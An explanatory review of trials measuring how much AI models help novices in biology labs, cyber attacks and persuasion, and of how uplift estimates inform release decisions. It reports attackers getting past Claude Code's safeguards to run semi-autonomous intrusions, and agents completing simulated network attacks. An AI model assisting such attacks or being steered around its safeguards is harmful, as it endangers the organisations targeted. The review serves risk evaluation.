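In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which presents evidence that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift. The researchers reconstructed what participants had done from the trial's records, participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one part of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. This choice requires no manual skill, so good advice should have been enough.

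In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Since only 12 of them completed the task, most of the failures appeared to have happened at the bench. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA at once, and the right ones were only some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt:

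| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 could not have succeeded in their last attempt, however good their technique. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded (41 per cent), compared with 12 of 56 (21 per cent) on the original count. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice, including on which materials to request. The finding also weakens the evidence from one of the 22 steps on which the model group was ahead, because people could pass that step by requesting many pieces, including wrong ones.

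Better advice might have noticeably raised the success rate. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the people without models. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed for another reason.

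Hands-on difficulty and wrong advice may therefore both explain the failures. The 17 people who made the right choices still failed, which suggests that the physical work was hard. But many people seem to have failed before physical skill could decide the outcome, since 31 used the wrong pieces or method. These counts cover only people with models, so they can't show whether the models led people to worse choices than they would have made from web searches. The counts also cover only one of the five tasks.

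A future trial could separate the two explanations by giving some novices a correct plan written by an expert and giving others access to a model. If the novices with the expert's plan failed as often as those with the model, better advice from models would not help much.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. This is plausible, especially for a task where so many people used the wrong pieces, but nobody has yet measured what novices in a laboratory would do with the better advice. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people often failed to use correct suggestions from a model. Novices who received correct advice on the DNA task would also still have to assemble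 the DNA and then produce the virus.

### Smaller trials and newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot, which had only ten participants, all employees of the laboratory who had never done this kind of work. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model, with a mode that carries out longer research. Participants had about three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

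On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when two of the five people with the model failed, compared with three of the four remaining people without it. If the model had no effect, the group with it would still lead by this much about one time in four by chance.

After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the comparison group, but the ones it describes add up to only two. Experts helped people in both groups who got stuck, so the second attempts don't show what anyone could do with only a model or a search engine.

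The pilot is more useful for its observations. In an early version, volunteers used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. o1 mostly avoided this error, but its long answers slowed people down. A question-and-answer benchmark would probably miss both problems.

Hong and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and either very small (ten participants or fewer) or limited to short tasks. None of these studies could resolve the questions left open by the Active Site trial.

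No published laboratory trial appears to have compared people with and without access to a 2026 model, or trained scientists with and without access to any model. These gaps matter because newer models seem to give better advice and trained scientists are better able to use it.

The closest evidence from 2026 comes from *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tests for AI agents, in which a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. All three runs succeeded, and sequencing confirmed the results. The model made some errors in the robot's programming language but consistently corrected them after receiving the error messages. It did better with the robot than in a computer simulation of the same work, perhaps because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulation. Simulated tests can therefore understate, as well as overstate, what a model achieves in a real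 laboratory.

Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 per cent, and the test had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift. It showed that a model can sometimes remove the need for manual skill by directing a machine. Olvera expects automation to incorporate more tacit knowledge over time, but notes that today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and must be recalibrated by experts for each new procedure. A novice would first need access to such a machine and someone able to set it up.

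## Uplift in cyber attacks and persuasion, and when the AI does the work

In the laboratory trials, people had to carry out the models' advice by hand. A cyber attack takes place on computers, so a model connected to the right software can carry it out as well as advise on it. Researchers first measured how much a chatbot helps people with cyber tasks, as they had in biology. By 2026, models given only a goal could finish exercises that nearly everyone in those cyber trials had failed.

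### Trials with human attackers

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial by Meta in which 62 staff volunteers attempted two simulated cyber attacks of similar difficulty. They spent an hour on the first with ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on the second with help from Meta's Llama 3 model. Half were specialists in attacking computer systems, and half had other technical backgrounds. The researchers counted the attack phases each person completed and measured how long those phases took.

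With the model, the non-specialists completed 22 per cent more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The specialists completed 6 per cent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-specialist finished a whole exercise in either hour. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could have detected only a large effect.

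Everyone also worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so practice could inflate the measured uplift. Suppose a person scores 40 points unaided, the model adds 5, and an hour's practice adds 10 to the next exercise. The person would score 40 and then 55, an apparent uplift of 15 points, 10 of which came from practice. Wan and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that some volunteers were short of time in the second hour, which would make the uplift look smaller.

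Having half the participants start with the model can fix this. In the same example, those participants would score 45 with it and then 50 without it, an apparent uplift of −5. Averaging this with the other half's 15 gives the true uplift, 5. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot study of people repairing insecure code, balances its tasks this way, so every task in the comparison appears in both conditions.

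A balanced design also needs fewer people than separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. It needs about a quarter as many if people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. But it assumes that people learn equally from both conditions. If they learned only 4 points' worth from an hour with the model, instead of 10, the estimate in the example would be 8 points instead of 5. Separate groups avoid this problem, so they suit longer trials in which people learn a lot.

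*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half did not.

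Most of the gains in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with more technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If each group had 40 novices and completion rose from 30 to 48 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain gains.

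Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed, so they would understate how much time AI saved if it enabled some slower people to finish.

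Safeguards probably reduced the uplift too. Half the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed at least three follow-up requests.

A hacking contest in which some teams used AI agents suggests that skilled people gain more from AI than less-skilled people do. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted 36 challenges. The AI teams completed more challenges. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the gains went to experienced teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker results with AI. The contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

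Skill in using AI may partly make up for a lack of skill in security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 contestants and found that people who knew little about security contests but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. This study had no control group either.

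### The same exercises without the people

After the RAND trial, some of the same researchers gave its challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model run software and write and test programs by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a program got stuck. People in the earlier trial had failed at the harder challenges, even though they had eight hours and could use a chatbot.

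This adds the AI-alone condition that the RAND trial lacked, but the models were newer and better, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap came from people failing to use what the 2025 models already knew. One agent also used progress that another had left on the target system, so not every run started fresh.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, given how little the researchers contributed, but they did not test it with novices. A novice would have to install the software, notice when it got stuck and decide what to do about it.

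Evaluators have turned to testing models alone partly because of results like these and partly because human trials are slow. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled between the start of the RAND trial and the publication of its results.

Company policies also call for such tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most policies include versions of two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Testing a model alone directly assesses the second threshold but provides only indirect evidence about the first.

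### What the simulated networks show

AISI's main test in early 2026 was an imitation company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

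A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second network, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

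Those networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no weakness planted for the model to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but the improvement over the older model is far too large to be luck.

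The tests were easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than intended. The network had automated protection but no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautions that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

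Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The results give A, the model's performance alone, but measuring uplift requires HA and H, people's performance with and without the model. For a novice, H on a network like this is probably close to zero, so the difference between HA and H is almost equal to HA. A high A shows how large HA could become. It doesn't show how close a real user would come to that level, because that person would also need a model without working safeguards and a way into the network.

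Safeguards may be a temporary obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that refusals hardly impeded the tests. If that lag holds, a closed model's performance with its safeguards off roughly predicts what anyone will be able to do with an open-weight model some months later. However, AISI warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps of spring 2026.

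### When the user supplies only a goal

A person who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work adds little to the result. What matters is whether the person can get it running properly. Let q be the chance of doing so. If people who fail at this fall back on their own ability, then

HA = q × A + (1 − q) × H,

and the uplift difference is

HA − H = q × (A − H).

As q approaches 1, HA approaches A, and the user's own ability at the task stops mattering. The synergy ratio S approaches 1 if the model alone does better than people alone.

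The table applies this to an invented task that an agent completes 60 per cent of the time:

| | Novices who succeed | Specialists who succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1% | 40% | 39 points |
| Agent that is hard to set up (20% of novices and 90% of specialists manage it) | 13% | 58% | 45 points |
| Agent that is easy to set up (90% of novices and all specialists manage it) | 54% | 60% | 6 points |

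Although both agents have the same ability, the hard-to-set-up one helps specialists more and widens the gap between them and novices, while the easy one helps novices more and nearly closes it. This difference could help explain why experienced teams gained most in the hacking contest while RAND's researchers found that an agent needed almost no expert guidance. A new installer or a simpler interface can therefore increase uplift without any change to the model.

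The formula leaves out what a skilled person might add once the agent is running. AISI thinks a human steering the agent could improve its results on the hardest network. If so, HA could exceed A for specialists, and expertise would still matter for the hardest targets. A trial could test this by giving novices and specialists the same agent and recording where each group intervenes.

Human trials usually count how many people succeed, but with agents the number of attempts per person can matter more. In one contest against human teams, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at the same time on different challenges. Suppose a person makes one attempt a week unaided, with a 20 per cent chance of success, and 50 attempts a week with agents, each with a 10 per cent chance. The expected number of successes per week rises from 0.2 to 5, an uplift ratio of 25. Measuring uplift per attempt would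 give a ratio of 0.5 and make the model look like a hindrance.

Cost limits the number of attempts. In July 2026, AISI put the price of one long run on a simulated network at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. A budget of $1,000 would buy 11 runs with either Claude model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five runs would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

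Cheap runs don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill, because every attempt will fail. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as the more expensive models. Failed attempts may also alert a real target's defenders, whereas AISI's networks had no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker can partly avoid this problem by trying many organisations once each, so a useful test would report the success rate per attempt, the cost, and how often the attempt would have been detected.

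The Frontier Model Forum describes an unresolved question about how to measure uplift when a model might help many novices cause modest damage or help a single actor carry out one attack at great scale. A trial that records whether each participant succeeded at one task captures only part of the first possibility and almost none of the second.

### Agents in real attacks

Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the company assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed Claude Code's safeguards and used the tool in its operations. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS, describes the result as a semi-autonomous agent that needed little human direction. The agent got into several organisations' networks at the same time.

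The case shows that attackers can delegate much of a real operation, but it is weak evidence about the size of the uplift. Anthropic itself assessed who was responsible and what its product had done. The agent made mistakes in its reasoning and methods, and it relied on openly available security-testing software, which is part of the baseline. A state-sponsored group may have had people who could do the same work. The agent would probably save such a group labour, since IAPS notes that operators can spend hours or days on the steps of an attack. Measuring that would mean comparing how many operations the same staff could run with and without the agent.

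A later case involves someone closer to the novices described in company policies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents from a server an attacker had used. He often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest, and he easily got past most of the safeguards. This suggests that q can already be high for someone with little skill. However, nobody knows what he would have managed without AI, and he may not be typical, since he left his records where researchers could find them.

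### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion is easier to test on people than a cyber attack is. Researchers can ask participants what they believe before and after a conversation, or count how much money they give, and the persuader's request can be harmless. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

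These results compare AI with human experts, so they are closer to A ÷ H for skilled people than to the uplift of a typical user. People who want to spread a false claim are rarely champion debaters. If they are less persuasive than the experts, handing the conversation to AI would give them more uplift than the comparison suggests. For an organisation that would otherwise hire professional canvassers, those professionals are the right baseline, but cost also matters.

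Suppose people give an average of £0.50 if nobody asks them, £1 after talking to a canvasser and £3 after talking to an AI. The average donation is three times as large with the AI as with the canvasser, but the AI adds £2.50 to the original £0.50, which is five times the £0.50 the canvasser adds. If each conversation costs £5 with the canvasser and £0.05 with the AI, a budget of £1,000 buys 200 conversations with the canvasser or 20,000 with the AI. The canvasser then adds £100 in donations and the AI adds £50,000, or 500 times as much. The lower price accounts for a factor of 100 and the larger effect per conversation for a factor of 5, provided that 20,000 people are willing to talk to the AI.

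The other possible baseline is a cheap message sent to many people. It may persuade a far smaller share of the people who see it, but reach so many that the total is hard to exceed. A trial of single conversations can't settle which approach persuades more people, because its participants have already agreed to take part. Asking for a charitable donation also differs from fraud, where the target may be suspicious and can check the story with a bank or a relative.

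Fraud can affect Meta's release decisions because its policy includes a threshold for models that enable widespread economic damage through scams conducted over long exchanges. In 2024, Wan and colleagues tested models on a similar task, with a language model playing the victims. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of Llama 3's attempts at 2.62 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo's at 2.90. The test had no real victims and no messages from human fraudsters, so it could rank models but not measure uplift.

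Many employers already train staff by sending them harmless imitation scam emails. A trial could use similar emails, randomly assigning people to write the messages alone, write them with a model, or leave the whole exchange to the model. It would then compare how many recipients respond and how many report the message. It should also record how long each message took, since a fraudster who fools the same share of people but writes a hundred times as many messages will find far more victims.

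## Estimating uplift for new models between trials

A human trial takes much longer than companies usually wait before releasing a model. They typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, according to Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial and wrote the account published by METR. That $1.9 million trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models launched while it was running. The participants began work in June 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, three months after Anthropic documented Claude Opus 4.5, which no participant had used.

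### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gap with regression, a statistical method that estimates one quantity from others. Their formula is

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ.

Each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark. Each β is a coefficient that shows how much the predicted uplift ratio rises when the matching score rises by one point and the others stay the same. Researchers would choose the coefficients that best reproduce the uplift measured in past trials. Estimating a new model's uplift would then require only its benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to get than trial results.

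The printed formula has no constant term, but a working version would need one. Without it, a model that scored zero on every benchmark would have a predicted U of 0, meaning that everyone with access to it fails. A useless model should have a U of about 1.

Suppose past trials gave this formula for biology:

U = 1 + 0.02 × (biology exam score) + 0.01 × (instruction-following score).

A model that scores 50 and 60 has a predicted U of 2.6. The prediction rises to 2.9 if its next version scores 60 and 70, and to 3.2 if a later version scores 70 and 80. If the rules call for a new human trial when predicted U is above 3, only the last version needs one. Vaccaro and colleagues would also run occasional trials as spot checks. They suggest the method mainly for minor new versions, which differ little from models that people have already tested.

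Cyber security would have its own formula, because the skills that help someone with biology may not help with hacking. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that its inputs be general coding tests and exercises in breaking into systems.

A prediction of 2.9 might have an uncertainty interval from 1.5 to 5.5. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so by their reasoning evaluators should use the upper end of the interval to decide whether to run a trial. But with intervals this wide, almost every new model would need a trial, so the regression would save very little work.

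### Too few results to fit

The same paper's survey of published trials contains nine numerical uplift ratios, all from biology, so none can be used to fit a formula for cyber uplift. Later trials add a few results, but they used different tasks and participants.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. Its benchmark scores are the same each time, so any formula based on them must predict the same uplift for all three. The spread must come from differences in tasks, participants and graders, or from chance. The three ratios average 1.64 and the two for Claude Opus 4 average 2.16, so the gap between the models is smaller than the spread for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

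With so little data, a formula can look accurate by chance. If four sets of random numbers replaced the benchmark scores, they would on average account for about half the variation among nine results. Using only results from the same task leaves even less data. Anthropic's results include two single-task sets, each with three models. With three points, the correlation with even a single benchmark would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant.

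Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which benchmark matters for uplift. Uplift predictions based on these scores could still be good while that pattern lasts, but they would fail if a developer trained a model to do unusually well on one of the benchmarks.

Saturated benchmarks, on which leading models already score close to the maximum, cause another problem. If models score 95 per cent on a benchmark with a coefficient of 0.02, a better score can raise the next model's predicted uplift by at most 0.1, however much more capable that model is. Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark, but they have to test the older models on it. If those models all score near zero, their scores can't explain why some of them gave people more uplift than others.

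### Whether better models give people more uplift

The regression assumes that uplift rises steadily with a model's own ability. The earlier medical trial by Bean and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. A trial with many models can test the assumption more directly.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts to work with one of 13 models or without AI. Expert graders scored the work from 0 to 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, and the best model averaged above 6. But people who used the models averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong.

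A forecast based on the models' own scores would have wrongly predicted that users' work would improve. People improved on the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Each year of model progress did cut the time per task by about 8 per cent, so the same set of models can show rising uplift in speed and flat uplift in quality.

The tasks were harmless and took about 26 minutes on average, and people used the models through a simple chat interface. Merali used training compute and release date as predictors, not benchmark scores. The flat result for quality is also uncertain, because an equal split would have put only about 36 people on each model. Someone who cared only about the result could have handed in the best model's answer unchanged.

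An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that quality did improve with larger models. In its trial, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. A tenfold increase in compute raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3 per cent. A coefficient estimated from one kind of work may therefore be wrong for another.

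The relation may also change suddenly when models can act on their own. AI gave people little measurable help with the harder challenges in RAND's cyber trial, but a newer model working as an agent later solved all of them. A formula fitted to the chatbot results would probably not have predicted that jump.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by giving the new model the same task used in the trial. In the relation U = S × (A ÷ H), H (people alone) is known from the last trial, and A (the model alone) can be measured in a few days. The main unknown is then the synergy ratio S. In the invented trial from the opening section, H was 6 per cent and S was 0.45. For a new model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, U would be 4.5 if S stayed the same, and 10 if users matched the model's own performance (S = 1).

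The range from 4.5 to 10 shows how much the result depends on the users. It is a better basis for a cautious decision than a single prediction. However, people who add something of their own could exceed 10. This method doesn't work for laboratory tasks that a model can't attempt alone.

### Getting the data from shared trials

More trials could provide the missing data. Vaccaro and colleagues want funders to require researchers to deposit their results in secure repositories, and they want government AI institutes to combine results from different companies. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers can't combine studies that use different definitions, outcomes and analyses. To address this problem, the specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest shared libraries of tasks, standard comparison groups and fixed versions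 of models.

Adding another model to a trial requires few extra resources if every participant can use every model, as in the Active Site trial, but such a trial produces only one uplift figure for all the models together. At two trials a year, ten figures would take five years. To get a separate figure for each of five models, a trial would need five groups plus a comparison group, which is 462 people at 77 per group.

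Each figure would still be imprecise. If 5 of 76 people succeeded without a model and 10 of 77 with one, the uplift ratio would be about 2, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 5.5. Written tasks with higher success rates are a more practical source of data for a regression, though they provide weaker evidence about laboratory work.

People also get better at using AI between trials. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that, for this reason, repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results. Including the same old model in every trial would help separate the effect of better users from that of better models. Suppose the old model's uplift ratio is 1.5 in the first trial and 1.8 in the second, while a new model's is 2.7 in the second. Chance aside, the rise from 1.5 to 1.8 reflects changes in the users or the baseline, and only the rise from 1.8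 to 2.7 is due to the new model.

This works only if the developer keeps the old version unchanged and available. Another specialist described a cybersecurity study in which the same model started refusing more requests during the design phase, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

### Replacing the participants

Researchers can also give a new model the questions people asked in an old trial and check whether its answers are better. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the older models' serious mistakes. The check is quick, but only the first question in each conversation is a fair test, because later questions depend on the old model's answers and better answers would have led to different questions.

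Better answers also don't always lead to success. Suppose bad advice contributed to 60 participants' failures in an old trial, and the new model gives good advice in 45 of those cases. If two-thirds of those 45 participants followed the good advice, and half of those who followed it managed the practical work, only 15 more would succeed. The check is more informative when the new model repeats the old mistakes, because its users would then probably fail at the same points.

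Another option is to have a language model play the participant. Simulated users are cheap enough to use in very large numbers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compares models across 48,540 simulated conversations, but leaves the relationship between the models' behaviour and outcomes for real users to future research.

Two studies compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 31 simulated users and 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found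 that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulations underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors.

These differences matter for uplift because real people often leave out information that a model needs. A simulated user who supplies everything at the start could make the uplift look too large. The comparison group would be even harder to simulate, because a language model playing a novice without AI would have to act as if it lacked knowledge it has and make the mistakes a real novice would make. Neither study tested this, since both measured how well an agent served its users rather than how much AI improved people's performance.

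Simulated users are more useful for preparing trials than for replacing them. One of the specialists in Paskov and colleagues' work suggests using AI agents in pilot studies, which could expose badly designed tasks before participants are recruited. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* finds simulated users suitable for broad comparisons between models, which could help researchers choose which models to test with people.

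Expert forecasts are also quick to collect, but most forecasters greatly overestimated how much models would help in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science studies too. A consistent bias would be easy to correct, but one laboratory trial can't show whether the forecasters' bias is consistent.

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues largely agreed about a repeat of the trial in 2026. The middle half of their forecasts of the success rate for people with models ran from 6 to 7.5 per cent. That agreement could give false confidence, because even if the true rate were 7 per cent, a group of 77 people could easily have anywhere from 1 to 10 successes, or about 1 to 13 per cent. The forecasters had also seen the same 2025 result and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached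 the same answer independently.

### Trials on a fixed timetable

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year at first, with several models at once. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks were still a good guide. He thinks that the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, and that experience should make later trials faster. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials.

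Even on this schedule, some models would go a long time without a result. If a trial starts every six months, and the sessions and the analysis take two months each, a model released just after one trial starts would have no result for ten months, and the average delay would be seven months. Adding new models partway through, as Active Site did, keeps a trial more current, but its result then describes a changing mixture of models.

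Righetti also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. It would continually recruit participants and observe them as new models came out. Evidence on each model would come sooner, but fewer participants would use each one. If 153 people joined over a year and a model was the newest for three months, only about 19 would use it and about 19 would be in the comparison group.

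The timetable suits closed models because a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards or withdraw the model after a bad result. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. The safeguards must already be close to ready, because building them can take months. Even then, the developer can't take back help that the model has already given.

Testing on a timetable doesn't suit open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a serious attack each month. If the company can fix the problem and does so after ten months, the model will have added about 1 in 1,000. If the model is open-weight and nobody can fix it, the total over ten years is about 12 in 1,000. The part due to this release would shrink as other equally capable models appeared, but finding the problem in a later trial would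 not reduce it.

An open-weight model therefore needs its trial before the developer releases the weights. A developer that doesn't want to make customers wait months could first offer the model through its own service, with safeguards and monitoring, and publish the weights only after seeing the trial's result.

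## From measured uplift to risk estimates and release decisions

Besides uplift, the harm to expect from a release depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. A model that gives everyone a fivefold uplift raises this to 0.5 a year. If easier access also leads another 100 people to try, and they succeed as often as the others, it rises to 1.0, ten times the original figure. A trial would still measure an uplift ratio of 5, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task. The ratio can also overstate the increase in risk. If only 20 of the original 100 people use the model and nobody new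 tries, the expected number rises to 0.18.

### A published estimate for cyber attacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues apply this formula to cyber attacks. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the total among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals (AT1) to nation states (AT5). For each kind of attack, they choose a number of attempts, a success rate and a loss per success that multiply to give that attack's share of the total. For example, they assign password phishing 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion.

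They then estimate what Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For phishing, they assume 20 per cent more attempts and a 12 per cent success rate for the extra ones, which gives 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The same steps for every kind of attack give these totals:

| Attackers | Loss without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added loss |
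|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: phishing and common malware | $120bn | 15–20% | 10% | 12% | $26.4bn |
| AT2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140bn | 10–15% | 17–20% | 20–30% | $23.3bn |
| AT3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150bn | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0bn |
| AT4 and AT5: the most skilled attackers | $90bn | 2–5% | 10–20% | 1% or less | $0.2bn |
| Total | $500bn | | | | $67.9bn |

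The success rates in the AT4 and AT5 row fall because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less-skilled people into very difficult attacks, where most would fail.

They compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. To bring the total below that, safeguards would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would cause. They estimate that publishing the model's weights would double the added loss to $135.8 billion, while filtering a public service would reduce it to $39.3 billion and restricting access to vetted customers to $0.32 billion.

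The assumed growth in attempts produces most of the $67.9 billion. If the extra attempts by AT1 to AT3 attackers succeeded no more often than existing ones, the added loss would still be about $55.5 billion. No uplift trial measures this growth, and Anterola and colleagues chose the percentages themselves. They also apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If the higher rates also applied to existing attackers in the three lower tiers, the added loss would be about $164 billion.

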